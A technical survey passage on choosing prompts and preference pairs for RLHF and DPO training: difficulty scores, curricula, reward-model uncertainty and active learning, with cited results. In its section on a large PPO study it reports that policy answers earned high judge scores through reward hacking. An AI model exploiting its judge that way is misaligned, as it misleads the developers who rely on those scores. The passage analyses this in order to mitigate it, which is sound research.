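Both reward models fit any set of within-prompt comparisons equally well, but the harder prompt by mean reward is B under the first model and A under the second. A team that drops the harder half of its prompts would therefore drop a different prompt depending on the model. The reward gap between good and bad answers is the same under both models, and it is larger for A.

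Real reward models score every prompt with one network, so these constants aren't arbitrary. Similar prompts tend to get similar constants, and the mean can still carry information about difficulty, although the preference data don't guarantee it. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to answers to the same prompt. Asking judges to compare answers to different prompts would tie the constants together.

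Under some scoring methods, a prompt's mean reward gives no information about its difficulty. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), an answer's reward is its win rate against the other answers to the same prompt. Each comparison splits one win between two answers, so the mean is one half for every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier teams normalized rewards to average zero for each prompt, which has the same effect.

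The gap between the highest and lowest rewards tends to grow with the number of answers. If rewards are normally distributed, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with five answers and 3.1 with ten. It also depends entirely on the two most extreme scores, which are the most likely to contain large errors by the judge. The standard deviation of the rewards uses all the answers and, like the gap, doesn't change when a constant is added to every reward for a prompt.

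### Hard prompts in DPO

In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of mean reward as a difficulty score. They sampled ten answers to each of the roughly 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts from the model they were about to train, and ranked the prompts by mean reward. For training, they sampled five answers per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. This is a single round of DPO on the model's own answers, so it closely resembles the first round of online training.

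They then trained one model on the hardest quarter of the prompts and three others on random samples of the same size from the remaining prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
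| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts improved all three models, though they improved the first two less than easier prompts did. Training on each quarter separately gave steadily better results as the prompts became easier. Dropping the hardest quarter from the full set slightly improved the Tülu and Mistral models.

Keeping only the easiest 30% of prompts gave the best results. The Tülu model then scored 38.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.4% on the full set and 33.5% on a random 30%. Xiao and colleagues chose the 30% cut-off by trying several values on the same benchmark, which probably inflates the result. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, the improvement over the full set was smaller, from 38.8% to 40.1%. The exact cut-off may not matter much. With two other reward models, keeping the easiest 30% gave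 39.5% and 40.1%, while dropping only the hardest 30%, as an earlier version of the paper did, gave 39.0% and 39.9%.

Selection also takes compute, which can be easy to overlook when looking only at the savings in training. Scoring 61,000 prompts with ten answers each takes 610,000 answers, twice the 305,000 needed to form pairs for the full set. A team that already samples eight or ten answers per prompt can reuse them for scoring without generating more, but it still has to generate answers for the prompts it will drop.

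Training the Tülu model on prompts ordered from easy to hard didn't help. It scored 33.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 34.4% in random order, a difference well within the benchmark's noise. Using better preferred answers for the hardest prompts didn't help either. Choosing them from 20 samples instead of five gave 33.2% and 33.6% in two trials, and taking them from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave 34.4% and 26.1%. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the model's capacity sets the limit, but answers from another model also make the pairs off-policy, which may have harmed the last two runs.

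The Tülu and Llama models both come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, so "capacity" can't simply mean size here. They differ in post-training, since the Tülu model had been through SFT only, while the Llama model was a finished assistant. One explanation is that hard prompts become useful once the policy can write at least some good answers to them. The gaps for hard and easy prompts would show whether this is right, but the published comparison doesn't give them.

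Some evidence suggests that the mean-reward ranking reflects difficulty despite the unknown constants. When GPT-4o sorted a sample of 800 prompts into four levels of difficulty, it agreed with the ranking in over 85% of cases. Rankings from two reward models with different training data and losses had a correlation of 0.72. Both models placed about 9,400 of the same prompts in the hardest quarter, which is 62% of that quarter, compared with 25% expected by chance. But the models would also agree if both gave low scores to certain subjects or styles regardless of answer quality, so their agreement doesn't show that every low-scoring prompt is hard.

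Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, had earlier reached a similar conclusion about preference pairs. They worked with fixed datasets of other models' answers, and measured the difficulty of a pair instead of a prompt:

1. Split the dataset into random halves and train a model with DPO on each half. Do this three times, which gives six models.
2. For each pair, calculate the DPO loss under the three models that did not train on it, and take the average.
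3. Train the final model only on the pairs with the lowest average loss.

A loss above 0.69 means a model trained on similar data ranks the pair in the wrong order. Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including the harder half of UltraFeedback lowered the win rate by 9.4%. The benefit came from leaving those pairs out, since shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them. Larger models could use more of the data. On a smaller dataset, the best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The method takes three times as much computation as an ordinary DPO run, because it trains six models on half the data each. It also tends to favour longer answers.

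Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not simply mislabelled. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, performance did not recover. This rules out labels that are mostly backwards, but not labels that are nearly random, because reversing a random label gives another random label. Correcting labels with a reward model raised the length-controlled win rate by less than one point, which suggests that bad labels explain only a small part of the problem. However, the "difficult" pairs may still include many near-ties, where the two responses are almost equally good. Near-ties would produce high losses for any model, and a model learns little from them even when the labels are correct.

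### Low-scoring prompts in a large PPO study

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from ByteDance, recommends nearly the opposite. The researchers used PPO to train models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters, starting with a pool of one million prompts. When they added five million new prompts, the smaller model's overall test score stayed at 37.7. In that run, performance peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

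For most tasks, a language model judged each answer against a reference and gave it a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For tasks such as creative writing, an ordinary reward model picked the best of several answers from the SFT model as the reference. Programs checked code and some other answers directly.

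About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, so the model seemed to be beating the references almost everywhere. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many were worse than the references and had earned their scores through reward hacking. The higher the score, the more frequent and severe the hacking. They therefore developed a selection method called Pre-PPO:

1. Score the new prompts using the smaller model's answers.
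2. Normalize the scores within each domain, such as mathematics or creative writing.
3. Keep the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, or about 500,000.
4. Add them to the original million and run PPO again.

Normalizing by domain removes any constant shared across a domain, but not differences between prompts within it. The researchers also changed the order of training, starting with coding prompts alone, gradually introducing mathematics and then moving to the full mix. This order follows how hard each judge is to fool rather than the difficulty of the prompts.

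Together, the two changes raised the overall score by 1.1 points on the main test set for both model sizes, and by 1.2 to 1.4 points on a harder one. The larger model's score in human evaluations rose from 64.4 to 67.6. On the harder test set, selection alone raised the larger model's score from 34.0 to 35.1, and training on code and mathematics first added another 0.3. The new order helped more in the subjects trained first, raising scores by 1.2 points in coding and 1.1 in science and mathematics.

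Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made results worse. This could be because only the lowest-scoring prompts are useful or, more simply, because the new prompts were poor and keeping fewer of them did less damage. Training on a random 10% would distinguish the two explanations, but the published ablations don't include that test.

### What could reconcile the results

The two low scores measure different things. Xiao and colleagues used a reward model's score, in which a low value may mean that the policy can't write a good answer, or that the reward model adds a low constant to the score of every answer to that prompt. The ByteDance researchers scored answers against a reference for the same prompt, so a low value means the policy has not beaten that reference. Since about 90% of the new prompts scored above parity, the lowest 10% were roughly those on which the policy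 matched or fell short of its reference. Many of these may have been only moderately hard. The high scores also left less room for useful differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation can reach 0.5 when the mean is 0.5, but only 0.22 when the mean is 0.95.

Reward hacking probably explains more of the difference. It builds up over thousands of PPO steps, as training repeatedly reinforces whatever the judge overrates. Xiao and colleagues made one short DPO run on answers generated before training, which left little opportunity for reward hacking, so a high score there is more likely to reflect a good answer. In a long run, or in the later rounds of online DPO, high scores may increasingly come from answers that exploit the judge's errors.

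The pattern of improvement in the ByteDance experiments supports this explanation. Scores on tasks checked by programs kept rising throughout training. Scores on tasks judged with a correct answer for reference rose until about step 2,800, and scores on tasks judged with only an SFT answer rose until about step 2,100. Pre-PPO matched ordinary training for the first 2,000 steps and pulled ahead only afterwards.

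The researchers also found that the prompts Pre-PPO removed from creative writing and role-play mostly had answers that differed widely, while those it removed from mathematics and logic mostly had answers that were nearly the same. Putting the mathematics and logic prompts back still improved results slightly, which suggests that most of the harm came from high-scoring prompts for which the judge was unreliable. These results also show a limit of using the gap as a score, because a wide gap on a creative-writing prompt may separate an honest answer from one that exploits the judge.

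Model strength could matter too. The PPO models were three to twenty times as large as the DPO models, and Xiao and colleagues found almost no penalty for hard prompts on their strongest model. Hard prompts also made up the entire training set in Xiao and colleagues' main comparison, but only about a third of the mix at ByteDance. AlpacaEval 2 tests ordinary chat, whereas ByteDance's largest gains were in science and mathematics, so the prompts that most resembled each test may have helped most on it.

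These explanations imply different rules for different situations. In an early round of DPO on a small SFT model, it is reasonable to drop some of the lowest-scoring prompts if the mix of subjects stays roughly the same. In later rounds with a judge that the policy can fool, very high scores are less trustworthy, and it is worth reading a sample of those answers before the next update. No published experiment has varied the algorithm, judge and model size separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

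### Curricula for answers that a program can check

Most recent work on difficulty comes from a different setting, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The judge is much harder to fool there, and the pass rate means the same thing for every problem. Koyluoglu made one of the more careful comparisons, using GRPO on the 37,970 mathematics problems. The proposed method tries to predict which problems will give mixed results before generating any answers:

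1. Sort the problems into nine bins by how many of the eight attempts before training were correct, from zero to eight.
2. For each bin, keep an estimate of how much the rewards vary among the answers to a problem, together with the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. To fill each place in a batch, draw a random value from every bin's estimate and take a problem from the bin with the highest draw.
4. After the answers come back, update the estimates for the bins just used and widen the uncertainty for the others, so that neglected bins get another chance.

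This procedure, a form of Thompson sampling, needs no extra answers during training. The alternatives below all used eight problems per step. Each accuracy was measured on 500 held-out problems and averaged over two runs, with the learning rate tuned for each method.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers generated per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 40.2% | 64 |
| Drop problems with zero or eight correct, once before training | 41.2% | 64 |
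| Fixed weights favouring hard but solvable problems | 41.6% | 64 |
| Thompson sampling over bins | 42.3% | 64 |
| Generate first, then discard problems with uniform results (DAPO) | 42.5% | 137 |

Accuracy was 37.5% before training. The two simple rules, which use only one measurement of difficulty, raised it by half to two thirds as much as Thompson sampling did. DAPO did about as well as Thompson sampling but generated more than twice as many answers, because it discards some of the answers it generates.

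The table shows one of the most favourable settings. Thompson sampling beat random sampling in seven of ten ways of dividing the batch between problems and answers, and its average advantage across all ten was 0.6 points. The best result in any setting was 42.9%, against 41.6% for random sampling. Tuning mattered as much as selection. In one setting, doubling the learning rate lowered the accuracy of random sampling from 41.0% to 36.9%. If methods are compared at a single learning rate, a gain that appears to come from selection could therefore be one that tuning would have produced.

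Thompson sampling cut the share of problems with uniform results by 55% to 96%, but the size of the cut did not correlate with the improvement in accuracy, so removing uninformative problems did not explain the gains. The variety of difficulty within a batch predicted the improvement much better, with a correlation of 0.88. However, when Koyluoglu increased that variety directly, accuracy rose by much less than the correlation implied, so the cause remains unclear. The model mainly became more reliable on problems it could already solve most of the time, and did not solve a wider range of problems.

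For preference training, the closest equivalent of a medium pass rate is a large variance in reward, not a medium mean reward. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) applies this idea to instruction following by looking for prompts whose answers get clearly different scores when a language model grades them against a rubric. A curriculum can also order the grading criteria instead of the prompts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* introduces criteria one at a time, giving half of the total weight to the newest criterion and dividing the rest equally among the earlier ones.

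A model can often get a problem wrong without seeming uncertain about it. In *Learn More with Less*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 10% of a mathematics dataset. Choosing the problems whose answers had the highest perplexity, meaning those to which the model gave the lowest probability, led to 30.8% accuracy, compared with 31.0% for a random 10% and 33.2% for the full dataset. Choosing problems on which the model's correct answers were also its more confident ones worked better. On models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, selecting such problems during training matched the results of the full dataset while using 30% of the data for updates. The policy still had to answer every problem in a batch before the selection, so the method saves computation on updates but not on generation.

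## How to measure where the model is uncertain

Active learning means choosing which examples to label by how much their labels should teach the model. In preference training, it usually starts by scoring prompts or answer pairs for uncertainty. Researchers use that word for at least four quantities:

- the entropy of the policy's answers, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many different answers;
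- disagreement among several reward models about which of two answers is better;
- a near-tie, where one model gives two answers almost the same reward;
- the amount by which a label would narrow the estimates of the model's parameters.

These scores can rank the same prompts in very different orders, and only some of them measure anything that more labels would reduce.

### Ties and disagreements

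A reward head is a small network on top of a language model that turns the model's representation of an answer into a reward. Suppose three reward heads each score two answers to a prompt, and the margin is the first answer's reward minus the second's. On one prompt, all three margins are close to zero, and on another, the heads differ in which answer they score higher.

| | Tied prompt | Disputed prompt |
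|---|---|---|
| Margins from the three heads | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 2, 0, −2 |
| Chance that the first answer wins, by head | 52%, 50%, 48% | 88%, 50%, 12% |
| Average chance | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of the margins | 0.1 | 2 |
| Expected information from one label | 0.001 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Average chance after one label for the first answer | 50.1% | 69% |

The average prediction is 50% for both prompts. On the disputed prompt, at least two heads must be wrong and a label helps to show which, but on the tied prompt a label is mostly noise. For the last two rows, we assume the heads are equally likely to be right before the label is known, then give more weight to those that predicted it.

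*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate the uncertainty of reward models, gives the standard formula for separating the two cases:

$$H(Y)=I(Y;\theta)+\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y\mid\theta)\big].$$

Here $Y$ is the label for a given pair of answers, and $\theta$ is the reward model's parameters. The total entropy $H(Y)$ is 1 bit for a coin flip. The last term, aleatoric uncertainty, is the randomness that would remain even if the parameters were known. The middle term, epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of data, so more labels reduce it. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the middle term, known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), as its selection score.

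### Disagreement among reward heads

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble and measure how far its members disagree:

1. Pass the prompt and an answer through a pretrained language model and take the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the network.
2. Feed the embedding to $K$ reward heads, which start from different random weights and train on the same preference data.
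3. Calculate the mean of their rewards, $\bar r$, and the standard deviation, $u=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)^2}$.
4. Set confidence bounds at $\bar r\pm c\,u$, where $c$ is a constant.
5. Combine the bounds for two answers. The chance that the first wins lies between $\sigma(\text{lower}_1-\text{upper}_2)$ and $\sigma(\text{upper}_1-\text{lower}_2)$.

*RewardUQ* uses 20 heads and $c=2$. In the example above, if each head's two rewards average zero, the bounds are 45% to 55% for the tied prompt and 2% to 98% for the disputed one.

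The condition that the rewards average zero matters because preference data leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, and that constant can differ between heads. Suppose three heads score two answers as 1 and 0, 5 and 4, and 9 and 8. Every head gives the first answer a 73% chance of winning, but the standard deviation of each answer's reward is 4, and the bounds on the preference run from almost 0% to almost 100%. *RewardUQ* limits this problem by adding a penalty during training that pulls each pair's rewards towards an average of zero. Taking the standard deviation of the margins, as in the table, removes the problem entirely.

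Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, make the same objection to uncertainty scores for single answers. They train a model that compares two answers directly, and score its uncertainty by how far a new comparison lies from those in its training data. The score identifies likely mistakes. On RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 labelled pairs, their model was right 87.3% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, raised accuracy to 90.6%, compared with 88.2% when the same number of pairs were chosen at random.

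Many ensembles save computation by training only the heads and freezing the language model underneath, called the backbone. The heads then share the backbone's errors. If the backbone gives two answers the same embedding, perhaps because it misses a subtle factual error in one of them, each head gives both answers the same reward. The ensemble then predicts a tie with no disagreement, however many heads it has. Training a separate set of small adapters inside the network for each member lets the embeddings differ, but it takes more computation. *RewardUQ* uses eight members for this version and tests it only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

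### DPO's implicit margin

DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward gives a margin at little cost:

$$\big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big|=\beta\left|\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right|.$$

Computing the implicit reward margin between two answers requires only their log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model. But a single model's margin can't distinguish a prompt whose answers are equally good from one where the model hasn't yet learned which answer is better, because it is close to zero in both cases. The margin is also exactly zero for every pair while the policy equals the reference, so it can't rank prompts in the first round. Replacing the reference with the current policy each round causes the same problem in every round.

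Researchers disagree about whether to select pairs with small margins or large ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) requests labels for pairs the model is unsure about, and trains on the model's own predicted label when it is confident. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, select pairs with the largest margins, hoping to catch those that the model confidently ranks in the wrong order. *CoAct* (2026) includes Muldrew and colleagues' method as a baseline but incorrectly describes it as selecting the smallest margins.

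The argument for large margins is that DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly by a wide margin. This is true of each wrong pair, but a selection rule also picks up the pairs that the policy ranks correctly. If the policy is wrong about a fraction $q$ of the pairs with margin $m$, their average weight is

$$q\,\sigma(m)+(1-q)\,\sigma(-m).$$

For any positive margin, the average weight exceeds one half, the weight of a tie, only if the policy is wrong more than half the time. At a margin of 3 and an error rate of 10%, the average weight is 0.14. Large-margin pairs could still produce larger updates, because the gradient also depends on how strongly each answer's probability responds to the parameters. In Muldrew and colleagues' main experiments, though, the model returns to its original parameters before each training run, so every selected pair starts with a weight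 of one half, whatever its margin was at selection.

### Entropy of the policy's answers

Entropy is the only one of the four scores that ignores preferences altogether. It measures how varied the policy's answers to a prompt are. Muldrew and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Sample $N$ answers to the prompt from the current policy.
2. For each answer, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens to get $\log\pi_\theta(y^n\mid x)$.
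3. Average over the answers and change the sign: $\hat H(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y^n\mid x)$.

Because the log-probabilities add up, long answers raise the estimate. A 20-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token contributes 20 to the sum, while a 200-token answer at −0.5 per token contributes 100, even though its tokens are more predictable. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects much of this, but not the effect of how open-ended the task is. If a user asks for a cat's name and the policy has 1,000 equally likely suggestions, the entropy is 6.9. The entropy is only 0.7 when a user asks whether two medicines are safe together and the policy says yes half the time and no the other half. The cat prompt scores ten times as high, although most of the names are probably fine and the answer about the medicines matters far more.

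*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states that entropy can stand in for uncertainty about preferences only if the policy starts from the reference model and that model is already well trained, so that varied answers reflect varied preferences. This assumption is hard to justify for a weak SFT model, whose answers may vary only because it hasn't learned how to answer. Entropy is also misleading when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the entropy is then close to zero.

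### How much a label would teach

Experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which measurements to make, offers a more direct score. Suppose the reward is a linear function of the embedding, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. For comparison $i$, let $\Delta\phi_i$ be the difference between the two answers' embeddings and $p_i$ the predicted chance that the first wins. The information that a set of comparisons provides about $\theta$ is the matrix

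$$\mathcal{I}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^{\top}.$$

Its inverse approximates the covariance of the estimated parameters, so more information means tighter estimates. The most common rule, D-optimality, makes the determinant of $\mathcal{I}$ as large as possible. Adding one comparison raises the logarithm of the determinant by

$$\log\!\big(1+p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi^{\top}\mathcal{I}^{-1}\Delta\phi\big).$$

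The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest for a near-tie. The factor $\Delta\phi^{\top}\mathcal{I}^{-1}\Delta\phi$ is the variance of the estimated margin, so it measures uncertainty much as disagreement in an ensemble does. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses chess to illustrate why both factors matter. A game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player, because everyone knows who will win.

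In practice, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Train a reward model and treat its last layer as the linear function, with everything below it fixed.
2. Compute $\Delta\phi$ and $p$ for every candidate pair.
3. Build $\mathcal{I}$ from the pairs that already have labels, and add a small multiple of the identity matrix so that it has an inverse. Each comparison adds information in only one direction. A 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 numbers in its embedding would otherwise need at least 4,096 comparisons before the first score.
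4. Select the pair with the largest gain, add its term to $\mathcal{I}$, and repeat until the batch is full.

Updating the matrix after each choice keeps the batch from filling with near-copies of one informative pair. Shen and colleagues use a faster approximation that scores all the pairs at once, but it gives identical pairs identical scores.

In an invented example with two features, past labels have supplied ten units of information about the first feature and one about the second. The estimated weights are 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

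| Difference between the answers | Chance that the first wins | $p(1-p)$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the first feature | 50% | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 1 on the second feature | 62% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 3 on the second feature | 82% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 12 on the second feature | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.30 |

The exact tie scores lowest because it concerns a feature the model has already learned. The best choice is a comparison in which one answer is likely to win and the two answers differ clearly on the feature the model has learned less well.

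This all depends on the linear approximation and on embeddings that capture the relevant differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), notes that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks. If two answers have the same embedding, the score is zero, as it would be with an ensemble of heads on a frozen backbone.

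*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the embedding with the gradient of DPO's implicit reward, which reflects every layer it covers. The method selects the pair whose gradient difference is least like those of earlier selections, and omits the factor $p(1-p)$. To keep the calculation manageable, it takes gradients only for small adapters and compresses them by random projection, for example to 8,192 numbers. Long answers tend to have smaller gradients, so the raw score favours short answers, whereas summed entropy favours long ones. *ActiveDPO* therefore scales all gradients to the same norm before comparing them.

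### What the information is for

D-optimality treats all parameters as equally important, but a developer may care only about ranking answers correctly. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a wide confidence interval does no harm if it lies entirely on one side of zero. A margin of 3 ± 2 is quite uncertain, yet the better answer is clear. A margin of 0.2 ± 0.5 is known more precisely, but its sign is still in doubt. Their practical rule is to label the pair with the largest value of

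$$\text{confidence width}-|\text{estimated margin}|,$$

where the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. The score is −1 for the wide interval and 0.3 for the narrow one, so the rule selects the pair whose order is unsettled.

Zhao and Jun also prove how many labels their rule can save. Suppose $d$ pairs share no features, so labels for one give no information about the others. One pair has a small margin $\epsilon$, and the rest have a margin of 1. A rule that considers only the width of the intervals needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to get every ranking right, because it gives every pair as many labels as the hardest one requires. Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest margin of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

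For a second, more elaborate algorithm, the main term in the number of labels is provably within a constant factor of the minimum that any method could achieve. The factor depends on the largest true margin. It is about 1.2 if no margin exceeds 2, but 19 if margins reach 5, so the guarantee is much weaker when some comparisons are very one-sided. The theory also assumes a linear model and no exact ties, because no number of labels could settle the order of a tie.

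Ranking every pair correctly may still be the wrong goal. When two answers differ by 0.1 in reward, the judge prefers the better one only 52.5% of the time, and choosing the worse one loses only that 0.1. The rule can therefore use most of its labels to avoid the mistakes that matter least. Zhao and Jun leave open how better rankings affect the final policy.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, address this by weighting each error in the reward by how much it would change the policy. They also allow for a judge whose preferences differ systematically from people's. If the judge likes long answers, its labels reflect both quality and length, and only part of the information in them concerns quality. Let $A$ be the apparent information about human preferences, $D$ the information about the judge's bias, and $C$ the overlap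 between them. The useful part is

$$A-C\,D^{-1}C^{\top}.$$

With one feature for quality and one for bias, this equals $A(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two features across the selected comparisons. At a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the apparent information remains. A developer could therefore learn more by including pairs in which the better answer is sometimes the shorter one, or by adding some human labels. In tests on real chatbot comparisons, the bias-adjusted rule did best, followed by D-optimality, random selection, and selecting near-ties.

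### Choosing prompts or choosing pairs

Most of these scores apply to a pair of answers, not to a prompt. Many "active" methods therefore pick prompts at random and decide only which answers to compare or which pairs to label. Xu and colleagues train on every prompt in their set, with four answers each, and use uncertainty to decide which comparisons need the stronger judge. Zhao and Jun give each prompt a single fixed pair, so choosing a pair also means choosing its prompt, but the choice then depends partly on which two answers happened to be sampled.

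Muldrew and colleagues choose prompts and answer pairs separately. They draw a large random set of prompts and keep those with the highest entropy, then generate pairs of answers for these and label the pairs with the largest margins. Lin and colleagues choose prompts and pairs together, by generating several pairs for every prompt and selecting from the combined pool. Both approaches must sample answers to many prompts they will not use, so they reduce labeling but not generation.

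A team can turn pair scores into a prompt score by sampling several answers to the prompt and taking the average or the maximum over all their pairs. Eight answers form 28 pairs. If the reward heads disagree about only one pair, the average is low and the maximum is high. The average is appropriate if the team will label a random pair, and the maximum if it will label the most uncertain one. The maximum tends to rise with the number of answers, so every prompt needs the same number.

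Selecting prompts and selecting response pairs have different effects on what the model learns overall. If every prompt contributes one pair, choosing that pair carefully improves the comparison but leaves the mix of prompts $d(x)$ unchanged. Selecting prompts changes the mix, as does dropping pairs that look too certain, but neither can add a kind of request that is missing from the pool.

### How reliable the estimates are

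*RewardUQ* tests the uncertainty estimates themselves instead of the models trained with them. It compares ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, a Bayesian linear head and a version of DPO that varies its predictions by randomly switching off parts of the network. These methods were built on general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on versions with up to 8 billion parameters already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The uncertainty models were trained on three preference datasets and finally tested on RewardBench.

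The Bayesian linear head measures uncertainty as $\sqrt{\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi}$, where $H$ is an unweighted version of the information matrix. It did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Methods with a frozen backbone did well when the backbone had already been trained to judge answers and poorly when it was a general model. Larger models were more accurate but still assigned high confidence to too many of their mistakes, so the overall scores improved less and less with size.

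The confidence bounds looked well calibrated, but the test penalizes a bound only if the observed frequency falls outside it. Bounds of 0% and 100% for every pair would pass perfectly and say nothing about which pairs to label. A more useful measure for active learning is the share of pairs that a model ranks wrongly even though the confidence intervals of the two answers don't overlap. *RewardUQ* calls these "confident false" predictions. Its ranking score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalizes confidence in wrong ones:

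$$\frac{CT}{T+0.2F}-\frac{CF}{F+0.2T},$$

where $T$ and $F$ count the correct and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ count the confident ones among them. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 pairs right. One is confident about 40 correct pairs and 5 wrong ones, and scores 0.34. The other is confident about 60 correct pairs and 12 wrong ones, and scores 0.38. The second model ranks higher, although a developer who labels only uncertain pairs would miss more than twice as many of its mistakes.

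Confident mistakes are a problem for every score in this section. If all the reward heads favour the wrong answer by a margin of 3, scores that look for small margins or disagreement will miss the pair. The information criterion will also give the pair a low score if its embeddings are similar to those of earlier comparisons. Selecting pairs with large margins includes these mistakes, but can't distinguish them from pairs that the model ranks correctly. Training on the model's own confident labels is even riskier, because it reinforces the mistakes.

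The only direct way to check for confident mistakes is to label a random sample of the pairs the model is confident about. If it is wrong on 5% of those pairs, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. The sample needs to come from the current policy's answers, not from a fixed test set.

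## Whether targeting uncertainty beats random sampling

An uncertainty score is useful only if training on the examples it selects produces a better model than training on the same number of randomly chosen ones. Random sampling is a strong baseline because it needs no extra computation and preserves the pool's mix of requests.

Small studies from 2024 and several later studies found that targeting uncertainty worked better than random sampling, but the most direct test in online DPO did not. The studies also differ in whether they choose prompts, answer pairs or both.

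### Early results with small label budgets

Muldrew and colleagues trained two models of about 800 million parameters, one to continue film reviews in a positive tone and the other to summarize Reddit posts. In each cycle, their method picked 128 answer pairs from a few thousand candidates for GPT-4 to label. Each candidate pair came from a different prompt, so picking pairs also meant picking prompts. The table gives win rates, averaged over nine random seeds, against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

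| Task and number of labels | Random | Highest entropy | Largest margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Choosing prompts by entropy alone worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing pairs with large margins worked better. On reviews, it gave a win rate of 82% with 256 labels, while random selection reached 84% with 512. Most standard errors were about one point or less, so the advantage over random selection is probably real, but on reviews it shrank from six points to two as the number of labels grew.

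In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about margins. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained with SFT and one round of offline DPO, and sampled eight answers to each of 20,000 new prompts. In one experiment, they used margins to choose one of the 28 possible pairs for every prompt. In another, they took a random pair for each prompt and used margins to choose which prompts to label. In both, choosing the smallest margins gave better results than choosing at random, and choosing the largest gave worse. A reward model provided the labels, and the same reward model and GPT-4 judged the trained models.

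They then combined the two kinds of selection over three rounds, with 5,000 labels in each. The model trained on small margins kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs improved for a round or two and then declined. This early experiment is the closest to online training, and it favours selection. Both models received the same number of labels, but small-margin selection took more computation because it needed 80,000 answers a round to find its 5,000 pairs, whereas random selection needs only 10,000.

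Yang and colleagues also varied how they split the label budget across rounds. Using more of it in the first round gave a GPT-4 win rate of 13.5%, compared with 13.1% for an even split and 12.1% for using more in the last round. With 805 test prompts, these differences are too small to establish which split is best.

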